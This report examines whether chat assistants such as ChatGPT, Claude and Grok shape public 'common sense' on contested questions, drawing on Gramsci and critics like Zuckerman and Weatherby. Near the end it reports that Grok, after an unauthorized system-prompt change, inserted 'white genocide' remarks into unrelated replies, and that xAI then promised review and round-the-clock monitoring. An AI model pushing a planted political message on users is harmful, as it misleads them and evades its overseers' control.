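# Chat assistants as everyday producers of common sense about contested questions

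## Chat assistants and the contested questions people ask them

A chat assistant is a language model that a company offers to the public as a conversational product. The best known include ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. People use them to draft letters, fix code and plan dinners, and sometimes ask them about questions that divide their society, such as abortion, immigration or how strictly to raise a child. Some critics draw on Antonio Gramsci, the Italian Marxist who wrote about how ruling groups win consent. They argue that the assistants' answers to such questions now help determine what the public regards as obvious, as schools, churches and newspapers used to.

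Suppose someone asks an assistant, without adding any context, whether the law should let doctors help terminally ill people to die, a question several parliaments have debated in recent years. The reply typically opens with a statement that the subject is difficult and that thoughtful people disagree. It then lists some points for changing the law (personal autonomy, relief from suffering, the record of places like Oregon) and some against (the sanctity of life, pressure on old and disabled people, the doctor's role as a healer), often followed by a paragraph on safeguards. It ends by offering more detail on either side or asking what the user thinks. If the user presses for the assistant's own opinion, the assistant usually declines politely or gives a very guarded answer.

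That reply doesn't look like advocacy, but it could have called the practice either "assisted dying" or "assisted suicide", and put the religious objection first or fourth. Without the paragraph on safeguards, the matter would have looked less like a problem of good regulation. These choices follow from how the company built and instructed the model, though no employee made them for this particular user.

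### Where values enter an answer

An assistant begins as a program that predicts text. In pretraining, developers run trillions of words from web pages, books and forums through a neural network and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word that came next. The network becomes a detailed statistical record of how people have written about everything in that text, including assisted dying. If newspapers in English supply far more of the text than sermons in Indonesian, the network will be more likely to produce newspaper phrasing. Developers also filter out spam, duplicates and material they consider toxic, and each filter reflects somebody's judgement about which writing to include.

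A freshly pretrained model will continue a text in whatever voice the text suggests, a bishop's or an internet troll's. Preference training narrows this range to something like a single character. In the standard procedure the developer collects pairs of answers to the same question and asks human raters which one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to give every answer a score *r* that fits the raters' choices, usually on the assumption that

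P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores for two answers mean that raters split evenly between them, and a wider gap means a more lopsided split. The developer then trains the assistant to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained model. Some companies replace part of the human rating with a model that judges which answer better fits a written list of principles.

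On contested questions, this training can turn a modest majority among raters into near-unanimity in the assistant's answers. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer that stresses autonomy, 40% prefer one that stresses protection of the vulnerable, and the pretrained model would have given the two equally often. The fitted gap in scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. In the simplest version of the training, the finished model gives the two answers in the ratio e^(0.405/β) to 1, where β is the weight of the penalty. With β at 1, users see the raters' 60–40 split. With β at 0.1, a common choice, the ratio is about 58 to 1, and users get the autonomy answer 98 times in 100. Actual training is messier, and raters may well reward balance, but the same amplification then favours one particular way of being balanced.

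Companies also write down how they want the assistant to behave. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. These rules reach the model mostly through training. Staff use them to brief raters, write sample answers, or set the standard by which another model grades. An instruction to put the best case for each side determines much of the reply on assisted dying, but not how many sides there are.

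The system prompt, which comes last, is a block of standing instructions that the company (or another business building on the model) places before the conversation and that users usually don't see. It can set the tone, rule out topics or name the sources to trust, and staff can change it in minutes because the model doesn't need retraining. In May 2025 Grok began to insert remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, and its maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt. Users noticed because the change was so clumsy, but a gradual shift in the instructions to raters would have been much harder to notice.

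### What counts as a contested question

In this report, a contested question is a question of value or policy on which informed people in a society disagree. The definition excludes factual questions that the evidence has settled, even if politicians still fight over them. For example, whether human emissions are warming the climate is settled, but whether a country should tax carbon heavily is contested. An assistant that gave equal time to "both sides" of the climate question would mislead its user. If it gave only one side of the tax question, it would be taking a position in a live dispute.

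Many questions are hard to classify as either factual or contested. Whether the death penalty deters murder is phrased as a factual question, but researchers still disagree about the statistics after half a century, and people's answers tend to follow their views on punishment. An assistant can defensibly say that there is no good evidence of deterrence, which seems to favour abolition, or that nobody has ruled deterrence out, which seems to favour keeping the penalty. Choosing which to put first is a value judgement about who should carry the burden of proof when lives are at stake. The best treatment is probably to separate the state of the evidence, which is a factual matter, from what to do when the evidence is weak, which is contested. Questions about the minimum wage or children's screen time can often be split in the same way.

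Whether a question is contested also depends on the society. Same-sex marriage provokes little argument in the Netherlands and a great deal in Poland, and Ugandan law punishes same-sex relations with imprisonment. People in very different places use the same few models, so the same sentence can be common ground in one user's society and take a side in another's. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), more than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English, and the fastest relative growth since 2023 has been in Africa and Asia.

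### How many people ask, and about what

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's collective weekly users at 1.2 billion in late September, up from 900 million in late February, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February, found that about half of adults use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. Among adults under 50, 57% use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those aged 50 and over.

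The most detailed account of what people do with an assistant comes from a study by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard, who ran automated classifiers over 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations on consumer plans. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarizes the results, which run to mid-2025. About 70% of use was unrelated to work. The researchers sorted messages into "asking" for information or clarification (49%), "doing", in which the user wants the model to produce something such as a draft or a program (40%), and "expressing" (11%). United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* puts practical guidance, which includes how-to advice and tutoring, at around 29% of the total, and reports that information-seeking had grown from 14% to 24%. The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* reports that only 1.9% of conversations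 were about relationships, feelings and personal reflection. In OpenAI's *From asking to doing*, published in August 2026, asking was still the largest category outside work, though at work people mostly wanted tasks done.

Surveys of young people give higher figures for advice, partly because they count people, while OpenAI counts messages. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that in a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% had asked AI for advice and 82% had used it to look something up. The 68% includes people who asked only once, and the advice may have been about acne or algebra homework. Still, the survey shows that asking an AI for advice has become normal at the age when many people form their first political opinions.

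Getting news is a less common use of chatbots. The Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at Oxford, based its latest Digital News Report on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of respondents use chatbots for news weekly, up from 7% a year earlier, as do 17% of the youngest respondents. Only 1% called AI their main source of news. The growth came largely from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe; Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* noted no rise in Britain or the United States. In the Pew survey, 13% of American adults said they get news from chatbots. Such figures vary with the wording of the question. Six months earlier, in Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, 9% said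 they did so often or sometimes and another 16% said rarely.

These users most often asked follow-up questions about the news (42%), and 33% had asked a chatbot whether a news source was reliable. They therefore use chatbots to evaluate the news as well as to get it. Trust in news from chatbots is higher among chatbot users (44%) than among people who don't use them (17%). It's unclear how much of this gap comes from experience with chatbots and how much from more trusting people being more likely to start using them.

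These figures don't isolate politics, and figures that do are low. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which uses data that Anthropic releases on how people use its model, found that politics accounts for about half a percent of Claude conversations in the United States, ranking 66th of 189 topics, next to home furnishing. Only 3% of the political conversations end in advice or a recommendation; the rest are overwhelmingly explanation and analysis. At most about one in ten American adults uses Claude, so its users are an unusual group. Elections raise the share of political conversations, by about 20% in states that held primaries in May 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) describes Mia Taylor, a voter in Los Angeles County who faced dozens of local contests a few weeks before July 2026 and turned to Claude with a photograph of her ballot.

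Surveys of voters find that more people ask chatbots about politics than the conversation logs might suggest. Britain's AI Security Institute found that around one in eight voters used chatbots to find answers during the 2024 general election. In the United States, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* found that 15% of respondents were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, while 58% were very unlikely to. Many of those who avoid chatbots will still see AI-written answers, because 62% of respondents said they would rely on Google Search, which often places an AI summary above its results. Six in ten American adults told Pew that they read such summaries.

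ChatGPT's users were sending over 2.5 billion messages a day at the time of the OpenAI study. If half a percent of those were about politics, the same share as in American conversations with Claude, that would be more than 12 million political messages a day. This is a rough guess, since it applies a share from one product in one country to another product worldwide. It may also understate the number of contested questions, because "politics" is a narrower category. A woman who asks whether to move her father into a care home, or a teenager who asks whether eating meat is wrong, raises a question on which informed people disagree, but a classifier could easily label both as practical guidance or general information. Nobody has yet published a count of contested questions.

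The finding that people rarely get political advice from Claude is good evidence against the fear that assistants are telling large numbers of people how to vote. It does less to answer the Gramscian criticism, because that criticism is about the background explanations that make some options look sensible and others odd, and most of these users ask for explanations.

### The argument in six claims

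The criticism is a chain of six claims that critics do not always distinguish. The first five are empirical and the last is philosophical. The third, that the answers change users' opinions, matters most, because without it there is no convergence or feedback. The fourth, that opinions converge, is less essential than it seems, because assistants that pushed different groups in different directions would still have shaped the opinions by which the public later judges them.

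1. People bring contested questions to chat assistants, in numbers large enough to matter for public opinion.
2. The default answer, meaning what an assistant says when the user has given no instruction about viewpoint and no information about themselves, carries a lean.
3. Users take up the view that the answer expresses or implies, often without noticing that they have done so.
4. Since so many people consult the same few models, opinions across the public converge.
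5. The converged opinions return to the models, through new training text and the preferences of raters and users, and they also become part of the standard by which people judge whether an answer is reasonable.
6. Public acceptance of the assistants therefore cannot by itself certify the values built into them, because the assistants helped to produce that acceptance.

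## What Gramsci meant by common sense and hegemony

Antonio Gramsci (1891–1937) grew up poor in Sardinia, studied linguistics in Turin and left university to become a socialist journalist. He supported the workers who occupied Turin's factories after the First World War, and in 1921 he helped found the Italian Communist Party. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antonio Gramsci*, the Fascist authorities arrested him in November 1926 despite his formal immunity as a member of parliament, and a tribunal later sentenced him to more than twenty years. He began the first of his thirty-three Prison Notebooks in February 1929. He died in the month his shortened sentence ended.

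In *Selections from the Prison Notebooks* (1971), the English edition cited here by page number, Gramsci tries to explain why revolution failed in the West. Many Marxists had expected economic crisis to bring capitalism down in the industrial countries. Instead the revolution succeeded in Russia, while in Italy the factory occupations failed and Mussolini took power. Gramsci argued that the Russian state had very little behind it, whereas in the West the state was "only an outer ditch", with a system of fortresses behind it (p. 238). The fortresses were the schools, churches, newspapers and associations that gave most people reasons to accept the order they lived in. An economic crisis could wreck the outer defences, as an artillery barrage does, and leave the trenches further back intact (p. 235). Revolutionaries in the West therefore had to win ground inside these institutions first, in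 a slow contest he called a war of position.

Gramsci wrote these working notes under censorship and never prepared them for print. He often wrote "social group" where he meant "class", and his key terms shift in meaning from one note to another. His editors warn that any firm statement about his overall theory involves some guesswork (p. xi).

### Common sense and good sense

The Italian *senso comune* is less approving than the English "common sense". It refers to the beliefs that a group takes as obvious and has never examined. Gramsci held that all people are philosophers of a kind, because their language, popular religion and common sense already contain a conception of the world (p. 323).

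Denise, a warehouse packer, might say that the government shouldn't pay more to people who are too ill to work, because people should stand on their own feet. She also believes that God helps those who help themselves, though she rarely goes to church. She would never cross a picket line, because her grandfather was a miner, and she knows from a magazine that stress causes heart attacks. She has never compared these beliefs with each other. Gramsci called such a personality "strangely composite", with Stone Age elements next to principles of advanced science. He wrote that history has left in each of us "an infinity of traces, without leaving an inventory" (p. 324).

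For Gramsci, common sense is plural, since every social stratum has its own (p. 326n). Even Catholicism, which the Church works hard to keep unified, is in practice one religion for peasants, another for town workers and another for intellectuals (p. 420). Common sense is also a product of history. Religion supplies its main elements, and each philosophy or scientific theory that reaches ordinary life leaves some sediment in it. It is so fragmentary that people can find anything they like in it (p. 422), and appealing to it therefore proves nothing. A politician who wants to cut sick pay can quote Denise on self-reliance, and a union organizer can quote her on picket lines.

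Gramsci also saw a "healthy nucleus" in common sense, which he called good sense (*buon senso*) and thought deserved to become more coherent (p. 328). His example is the popular phrase about "being philosophical" when something goes wrong. People use it to counsel resignation, but also to encourage one another to think before acting on impulse. Denise's good sense includes knowing that a bad back can put anybody out of work, because she has watched it happen to people on her shift. Gramsci thought criticism should start from this sort of knowledge and develop it, instead of importing a finished science from outside (pp. 330–31). He did not strictly separate common sense from good sense, and in one note he runs the two terms together and praises both for finding the simple cause close at hand (p. 348).

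### Contradictory consciousness

When her workmate Tom hurts his back, Denise organizes a collection for him and takes over his heavy lifting so that he can keep his job. She doesn't ask whether he brought the injury on himself. Her help for Tom fits badly with what she says about standing on one's own feet.

Gramsci analysed this kind of split in a passage on what he called the active man-in-the-mass (p. 333). Such a person changes the world by working with others, and this work contains an understanding of the world, although the person has no clear theory of it. The person also has an explicit view, mainly verbal, that was inherited from the past and absorbed without criticism. Gramsci wrote that one might almost say the person has two theoretical consciousnesses, or a single contradictory one.

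Gramsci thought that when great masses of people profess one view of the world and act on another, the contrast must have a social cause. He accepted hypocrisy or self-deception as an explanation for a few individuals, and even for groups of a certain size, but not on that larger scale (pp. 326–27). He argued that a subordinate group has an embryonic conception of its own, which shows in flashes when the group acts as a whole. Out of intellectual subordination, the group affirms in words a conception borrowed from another group. It sincerely believes that it follows this borrowed conception, and in normal times it does.

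The verbal view also influences moral conduct and the direction of the will, often strongly enough that the contradiction prevents any decision and leads to political passivity (p. 333). Suppose the union asks Denise to sign a petition for better statutory sick pay. She thinks of Tom and picks up a pen, but then it occurs to her that people ought to look after themselves, and she puts the petition in a drawer. The existing policy faces one fewer objection, even though nobody forced or persuaded her to oppose sick pay.

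The verbal view comes from another group in the passage on page 327 and from the past in the one on page 333. These sources are often the same, since a ruling group's ideas can persist after the group is gone. But Denise inherited her rule about picket lines from her own side.

A harder problem is that Denise may not be contradicting herself. She could consistently believe, as many thoughtful conservatives do, that people owe help to workmates they know and that the state shouldn't tax strangers to provide it. An observer who dislikes the opinion can always call it borrowed, and Gramsci gives no procedure for deciding whether it is. He comes closest to a criterion when he contrasts a conception that the environment imposes mechanically with one that a person works out consciously and critically (p. 323). If somebody points out the tension and Denise defends the distinction between workmates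 and strangers and applies it to other cases, the view is probably her own by now, but probably not if she just repeats the slogan. The idea can therefore be tested, though not with a survey question or a single remark.

### Hegemony and civil society

Denise learned to believe in standing on her own feet from teachers, the newspaper her father read, a sermon or two and the company's induction day, without anyone ordering her to. Gramsci called this kind of leadership, which a group exercises largely with the consent of those it leads, hegemony. A group dominates its opponents, by armed force if necessary, but leads its allies. It has to lead before it can take power and must go on leading afterwards (pp. 57–58). The mass of the population gives "spontaneous" consent (the quotation marks are Gramsci's) to the general direction of social life because the dominant group enjoys prestige and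 confidence (p. 12). The state uses its coercive power to discipline those who refuse consent, and holds it in reserve for moments when consent fails more widely.

To win consent, the leading group also has to take account of the interests of the groups it leads and make real economic sacrifices, though never ones that touch the core of its own position (p. 161). Denise's acceptance of the system rests partly on her paid holidays, pension and some sick pay, so she has not merely been tricked. Gramsci adds that governments try to make force appear to rest on the majority's consent, as expressed by newspapers and associations, and that in some situations they artificially multiply these newspapers and associations (p. 80n). Later critics have denied that subordinate groups consent even in this qualified sense.

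Civil society is the set of institutions, "commonly called 'private'", through which a group organizes consent (p. 12). It has no formal sanctions or compulsory obligations, yet it exerts a collective pressure and changes how people think and behave (p. 242). Denise might get odd looks in the canteen for saying that benefits are too low, even though no court will fine her. Gramsci named the school and the Church as the largest cultural organizations in every country by number of employees. He then listed newspapers, magazines and the book trade, and added that doctors, army officers and lawyers do a fair amount of cultural work as part of their jobs (p. 342).

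### Intellectuals, organic and traditional

Gramsci called the people who do this work intellectuals, and he defined them by their function in society rather than by their talent or how much thinking their work involves. Everybody thinks, so in one sense everybody is an intellectual, but not everyone has the function of one, just as frying a couple of eggs doesn't make a person a cook (p. 9). That function is to organize and connect. Intellectuals act as the dominant group's "deputies" in winning consent and running the state (p. 12), and they range from the creators of science, philosophy and art to the humblest people who administer and pass on existing knowledge (p. 13). This definition includes the personnel officer who drafts the warehouse's absence policy but excludes a brilliant recluse whom nobody reads.

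Organic intellectuals develop along with a social group and make it aware of its own role. The capitalist entrepreneur, for instance, creates the industrial technician, the economist and the organizers of a new culture and a new legal system (p. 5). Workers can produce organic intellectuals too, largely through a political party. Denise's shop steward is a modest example.

Traditional intellectuals, typically the clergy, already exist when a new group rises, and they seem to represent a continuity that no upheaval has broken (p. 7). Traditional intellectuals believe they are independent of whoever rules. Gramsci thought this belief was mistaken but had important effects. He teased the philosopher Benedetto Croce for feeling close to Plato and Aristotle while openly acknowledging his links with the heads of Fiat and the chemicals firm Montecatini (p. 8). Whether a group counts as traditional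 depends on the period, because the same clergy had once belonged organically to the landed aristocracy.

A group on its way to power tries to win over the traditional intellectuals, and succeeds faster if it has already produced organic ones (p. 10). Traditional intellectuals are useful to the group because they seem to have less at stake. When the warehouse's owner says that generous sick pay breeds idleness, Denise remembers that the owner would have to pay for it. She is less wary when a priest, a doctor or a professor on the radio says the same thing.

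### Whether hegemony belongs to the state as well

Gramsci defined the state in more than one way. In one note, civil society corresponds to hegemony and the state to direct domination (p. 12), and many summaries of Gramsci give only this version. Elsewhere he defined the state as political society plus civil society, or "hegemony protected by the armour of coercion" (p. 263). In this sense, which he called integral (p. 239), the state includes every activity by which a ruling class justifies its dominance and wins the active consent of the ruled (p. 244). Parliament, the courts and the government are all organs of hegemony, in different degrees (p. 246). In another note he called the distinction between civil society and the state merely methodological, since in reality they are one and the same (p. 160).

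Gramsci's editors, Quintin Hoare and Geoffrey Nowell Smith, compared these formulas and concluded that he never found a single satisfactory conception of either term (pp. 206–09). They referred readers to a 1960s debate about Gramsci's theory of the state between two of his interpreters, Norberto Bobbio and Jacques Texier.

The wider reading fits the texts better. Gramsci counted schools and courts among the most important activities by which a state educates its population, and said that many "so-called private" initiatives serve the same end (p. 258). The wider reading also fits Denise's experience. She learned about self-reliance from a state school, and still does from the benefits office, whose letters treat every claimant as a possible cheat. Those letters both persuade and threaten. It therefore seems best to treat consent and coercion as separate functions that one institution can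 perform together. Public and private institutions alike can produce consent and be part of the system of rule.

### What common sense is not

In everyday English, common sense means sound practical judgement, such as knowing not to lift a heavy box with a bent back. Gramsci's editors point out that this is closer to what he called good sense (p. 322). Readers who miss the difference tend to take his "common sense" as a compliment to the people, or his criticism of it as an insult.

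Public opinion is what people say about an issue currently under discussion, and pollsters can record it. Denise's "no" to higher benefits is an example. The common sense is the underlying assumption that being unable to work is the individual's problem, which makes the question seem to be about generosity. Opinion on benefits may swing by ten points in a year without that assumption changing.

Propaganda has an author with a purpose. A government that put up posters against benefit fraud would be making propaganda, and a slogan from the posters might become part of common sense, with its source soon forgotten. Most of what Denise believes has no such author. Gramsci also called it empty rhetoric to expect propaganda and persuasion alone to fit civil society to a new economic structure (pp. 208–09).

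The idea closest to Gramsci's account of borrowed conceptions is false consciousness. Friedrich Engels used the phrase in the 1890s for thinkers who do not know what really moves them, and later Marxists applied it to workers who mistake their own interests. But Gramsci rejected the view that ideology is "pure" appearance. He argued that the ideologies a society's structure makes necessary organize great masses of people, and form the ground on which they become conscious of their position and struggle (pp. 376–77). On his account, Denise already has the better view, at least in how she treats Tom, and no one needs to bring her the truth from outside. Gramsci may not escape the arrogance of the older idea, though, because somebody still has to decide which of her two views is better.

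AI researchers use "commonsense" differently from Gramsci. Their tests of "commonsense reasoning" check whether a program correctly predicts that a dropped glass will break, or identifies "it" as the trophy in "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too big." This knowledge is nearly universal and has little to do with power, so we can't infer a model's politics from a good score. The two meanings overlap in tests of social reasoning. For example, the expected answer to a question about what a person would normally do when a colleague falls ill includes a norm about how people should behave.

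### An attempt to measure shared belief

Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts, computational social scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, published a method for measuring common sense in 2024. They write in the abstract, reprinted in Lewis (2024), *Who Knows*, that nobody had established empirically what makes a claim commonsensical or how widely people share such claims. They used ratings from 2,046 people, according to *Commonsensicality*, a summary by their own laboratory, CSSLab. The ratings covered 4,407 claims, and This Is Beirut, a Lebanese news site, reports that plainly worded claims about real-world facts were rated the most commonsensical.

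As Whiting explains in CSSLab's *Researchers examine the self-serving fiction of 'objective' political news*, the measure covers both whether people agree with a claim and whether they know that others agree. For whole populations, Whiting and Watts look for a fraction *p* of people who all share the same fraction *q* of the claims. If 60 out of 100 people all accepted the same 20 out of 100 claims, *p* would be 0.6 and *q* would be 0.2. Whiting and Watts found that only a small fraction of people agree on more than a small fraction of claims.

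That result fits Gramsci's view that a society has more than one common sense. The second ingredient fits too, since in his account an ordinary person holds on to a belief partly because so many like-minded people can't all be that wrong (p. 339). The method leaves out most of the rest of his account. It records what people say, so it would capture Denise's opinion on self-reliance but miss the collection for Tom. If she agreed with two conflicting claims, it would count her agreement with each and miss the conflict. It doesn't account for a claim's history, so a proverb and last year's advertising slogan can get the same score. Nor does it identify which group benefits when a claim passes as obvious. Whiting and Watts were not trying to measure any of this, but a high score on their scale can't show that a belief supports anybody's leadership.

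### Tests for a producer of common sense

Gramsci thought that good arguments help spread beliefs, but mainly among people who have already lost faith in their old views. The authority of experts also helps, but every side has its experts (p. 338). Someone who loses an argument to a cleverer opponent seldom changes sides. He assumes that somebody in his own group could have answered, and he remembers having once heard convincing reasons, even if he can't repeat them (p. 339). Winning a single exchange is therefore poor evidence of hegemony. Taken together, these passages yield five conditions that a newspaper, a parish or a chat assistant would have to meet, though the notebooks don't list them.

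1. *Reach and repetition.* It addresses large numbers of people and keeps doing so. The Church held its followers by repeating the same arguments indefatigably, and lost a great many when the French Revolution broke the contact (p. 340).
2. *Consent.* People can ignore it without a penalty, and accept what it supplies because they trust it or the group behind it (pp. 12, 242).
3. *Effect on conduct.* Its ideas pass into what people take for granted, and so into what they do or fail to do (pp. 333, 423–24). A doctrine that stays among specialists does not qualify.
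4. *A link to a leading group.* It performs the intellectual's function of connecting the public to a particular group's direction of society, whether or not its staff see themselves that way (pp. 7–8, 12).
5. *Contact in both directions.* It learns from the people it teaches, because every teacher is also a pupil (p. 350). Italy's Popular Universities, which offered adult education, met real enthusiasm but lacked this organic link, and Gramsci compared them to merchants handing out trashy baubles in exchange for gold (p. 330).

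The newspaper that Denise's father read would probably have passed this test. It came every morning, and he bought it by choice. The family picked up its phrases, and Denise still uses them. The proprietor and his friends favoured low taxes, while the editor could judge from the letters page and sales figures how far readers were willing to follow.

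## Whether a chat assistant works as an institution of civil society

Suppose Denise, before she puts the sick-pay petition in a drawer, asks a chat assistant what statutory sick pay is and whether raising it would be a good idea. Within seconds she gets a few short paragraphs on what the law guarantees, who pays, why supporters want more and what small employers fear. The union's leaflet was written for people who already knew all this. In her father's newspaper she would have read what to think of the petition, but probably not the weekly rate of sick pay.

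Explaining contested questions is part of the function Gramsci assigned to intellectuals, and a chat assistant does this whether or not it has an intellect.

The largest assistants also have wide reach, with more than a billion weekly users, an audience that only the biggest churches can match. Few of these users ask about politics, but an assistant may still gain political influence by helping them with other things. In Gramsci's Sardinia, people listened to a parish priest about land reform because he baptized children, wrote letters for people who couldn't write and came when somebody was dying. An assistant that helps someone get a refund on a washing machine probably earns some of the same trust.

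Nobody punishes Denise for ignoring the answer. People consent less fully when the text appears unasked, as Google's AI summaries do, or when an employer installs an assistant on every work computer. The assistant also doesn't pay Denise's wages and seems to have nothing to gain from her, which gives her a reason to trust it that she doesn't have with the warehouse's owner. Gramsci's traditional intellectuals drew their authority from the same apparent independence. We would need experiments, rather than a comparison of institutions, to find out whether the answer changes what she does with the petition.

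The form of the contact is where the assistant departs most from the older institutions.

| | Newspaper | School | Parish priest | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Daily, for those who buy it | Compulsory for about ten years | Weekly, and at births, weddings and deaths | Whenever the user has a question |
| Who answers for the message | A named editor | The teacher and the education ministry | The priest and his bishop | A company, though nobody there wrote the reply |
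| Who else hears it | Every reader | The class | The congregation | Nobody, word for word |
| How people answer back | Letters, or buying another paper | In class, within limits | In private, or by staying away | At once, and the next reply takes it into account |

When the newspaper called strikers greedy, everyone in the canteen had seen the headline, and the shop steward could hold it up and reply to it. He can't do that with the answer the assistant gave Denise, because the workmate who asked the same question got different words, perhaps with the arguments in another order. To criticize an assistant fairly, somebody first has to ask it hundreds of questions to find out what it tends to say.

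The lack of an editor matters for a similar reason. CJR's *Study Guide Supremacy* (2025) criticizes many models for not keeping journalistic standards when they rehash the journalism they were trained on. When Denise corrects an assistant, only she sees the correction, whereas a newspaper can print one for all its readers.

A chat assistant hardly looks like an association, but its lack of members and an elected committee doesn't disqualify it as an institution of civil society. In a note on the material side of a ruling class's ideology, Gramsci counted libraries, clubs and even the layout and names of streets among the things that influence public opinion. It also doesn't matter much that the assistant is a commercial product, since newspapers are too. Unlike a newspaper, an assistant responds to its users, and because it adapts to each of them, it has less need to take one editorial position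 for everyone.

A more serious doubt is whether "institution" is the right word. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* argues that people should view large models as a way of using information other humans have accumulated, comparable to print, markets and state bureaucracies, rather than as intelligent agents. On that view, Denise's assistant resembles the printing press more than the newspaper. The comparison fits a model that has only been pretrained, which will continue a text in anybody's voice, but it fits the finished assistant less well because a company has given the assistant a manner, rules and topics to avoid, much as a newspaper has a house style.

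### Zuckerman's lecture

The fullest Gramscian case against the assistants is *Gramsci's Nightmare*, a lecture by the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman (2025). Zuckerman has spent two decades with Global Voices, a network that promotes blogs and social media from poorer countries. His argument starts from the observation that models learn things in pretraining that nobody programmed, such as that cars drive on roads.

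Models also pick up prejudices from their training text. Zuckerman reports that a model asked for a sentence about a woman is three to six times as likely to give her a stereotypically female job as a stereotypically male one. He also describes an experiment in which researchers asked models which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was the bad driver. The model trained on C4, a large collection of web text, favoured the Jewish character, one trained on the *New York Times* showed a smaller gap, and one trained on Al Jazeera showed none. So the choice of text makes a difference, which is hopeful as well as worrying.

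His third premise is that a narrow group wrote the text. The writers were disproportionately Wikipedians, bloggers, Reddit users, journalists and academics from rich Western countries. Zuckerman counts himself among them. His blog supplied 400,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to C4 and ranks 42,458th among its sources. Wikipedia ranks second and Global Voices 876th. He estimates that Indonesian has about 200 million speakers, but there is too little Indonesian text online to contribute much.

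Such gaps are rarely visible in the models' answers. A Kashmiri colleague of Zuckerman's uses ChatGPT to generate writing prompts and gets good ones for stories set in London or Paris. It produces generic "developing world" details for Srinagar that would fool an American but no one from the city. Zuckerman calls this worse than silence, since readers could at least notice a visible gap.

Zuckerman then argues that even the owners have trouble changing these values. Elon Musk badly wants his company's assistant, Grok, to agree with him, and his engineers have had to resort to crude instructions in the system prompt. The models' output also becomes training text for later models, which locks the values in. Earlier ruling groups had to keep reasserting their hegemony through schools, churches and the press, but Zuckerman fears that language models will do this for them automatically.

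The premise about owners is the weakest. Zuckerman says it is "safe to assume" that Musk's engineers have tried everything, including fine-tuning (further training) on the works of Ayn Rand, but he offers no evidence. He also cites a preprint. *How Woke Is Grok?* tested five models on pairs of contradictory statements and found that Grok agreed with the others on nearly all of them. One pair was about whether the earth is 6,000 or billions of years old. Models that agree on a settled question like that may still disagree on a contested one, such as sick pay.

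It is also unclear whose hegemony this is. Gramsci's leading groups had economic power, while Zuckerman's bloc of bloggers and encyclopedia editors doesn't own the AI companies. He also says the models' values are closer to his own than to Musk's. *Propaganda is all you need* (2024) gives a more orthodox Marxist answer, which is that companies that train models are almost always for-profit and therefore steer them towards "the capitalist/liberal side". It adds that models from Mistral, a French company, are slightly to the left of GPT and Claude because French politics is further left.

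Gramsci's account of traditional intellectuals could reconcile the two. A rising group gains authority by absorbing writers who seem independent of it, and the AI companies have absorbed the writing without having to win over the writers. To show that this serves the companies, though, a critic would need to find answers slanted in their favor on matters that affect their core interests, such as copyright, corporate tax or the regulation of AI. A profit motive alone would not be enough evidence, because it could just as well lead a company to tell customers whatever keeps them subscribing.

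### Weatherby's ideology machine

Leif Weatherby, a literary scholar at New York University, had reached a related view in 2023. His Jacobin essay *ChatGPT Is an Ideology Machine* opens with a statement that Vanderbilt University's diversity office issued after a shooting at Michigan State University. The statement called on people to come together and promote "a culture of inclusivity", and a footnote credited ChatGPT with the first draft. After an outcry, the office apologized the next day. Weatherby calls the statement boilerplate, and only the footnote made it remarkable. The model could produce the expected phrases because institutions had written them so often. Weatherby says such systems bring ideology to the surface, and do so quantitatively, for the first time.

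Weatherby developed the idea in his book *Language Machines* (2025). Programmable Mutter's *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author* describes one of its examples. Weatherby asked a model about *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, a famous work co-written by the philosopher Theodor Adorno, and got a fairly accurate summary. When he asked about a colleague's book on Adorno's circle and mathematics, the model repeatedly described mathematics as "socially constructed", which is not the colleague's view. Weatherby suspects that the words "mathematics" and "critical theory" triggered a "semantic package" from the culture wars, in which left-wing academics and their far-right enemies both keep using the phrase "socially constructed".

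Gramsci's common sense consists largely of such packages. Weatherby thinks the models' mistakes could supply part of the inventory that Gramsci found missing, because they show which ideas tend to appear together. He differs most from Zuckerman here. Zuckerman mainly wants to put different texts into the models, whereas Weatherby holds that any body of text will have its packages and that readers need training in rhetoric to spot them. Barnes (2026), in *Language Machines*, a review for the CIA's in-house journal, finds the approach useful but thinks Weatherby generalizes too much, since some of what the models write is neither ideological nor kitsch.

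According to this theory, language can have biases but not goals. The theory can explain why a model uses the phrase "a culture of inclusivity" when nobody has told it to, but not what happens when the model's owner dislikes the phrase.

### What happened to Grok in 2025

Musk's company xAI runs Grok on X, the social network he also owns. After Grok's "white genocide" remarks in May 2025, xAI said in a statement quoted by IT-Online that an unauthorized change to Grok had violated its "internal policies and core values". The company had already given a similar explanation once that year. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

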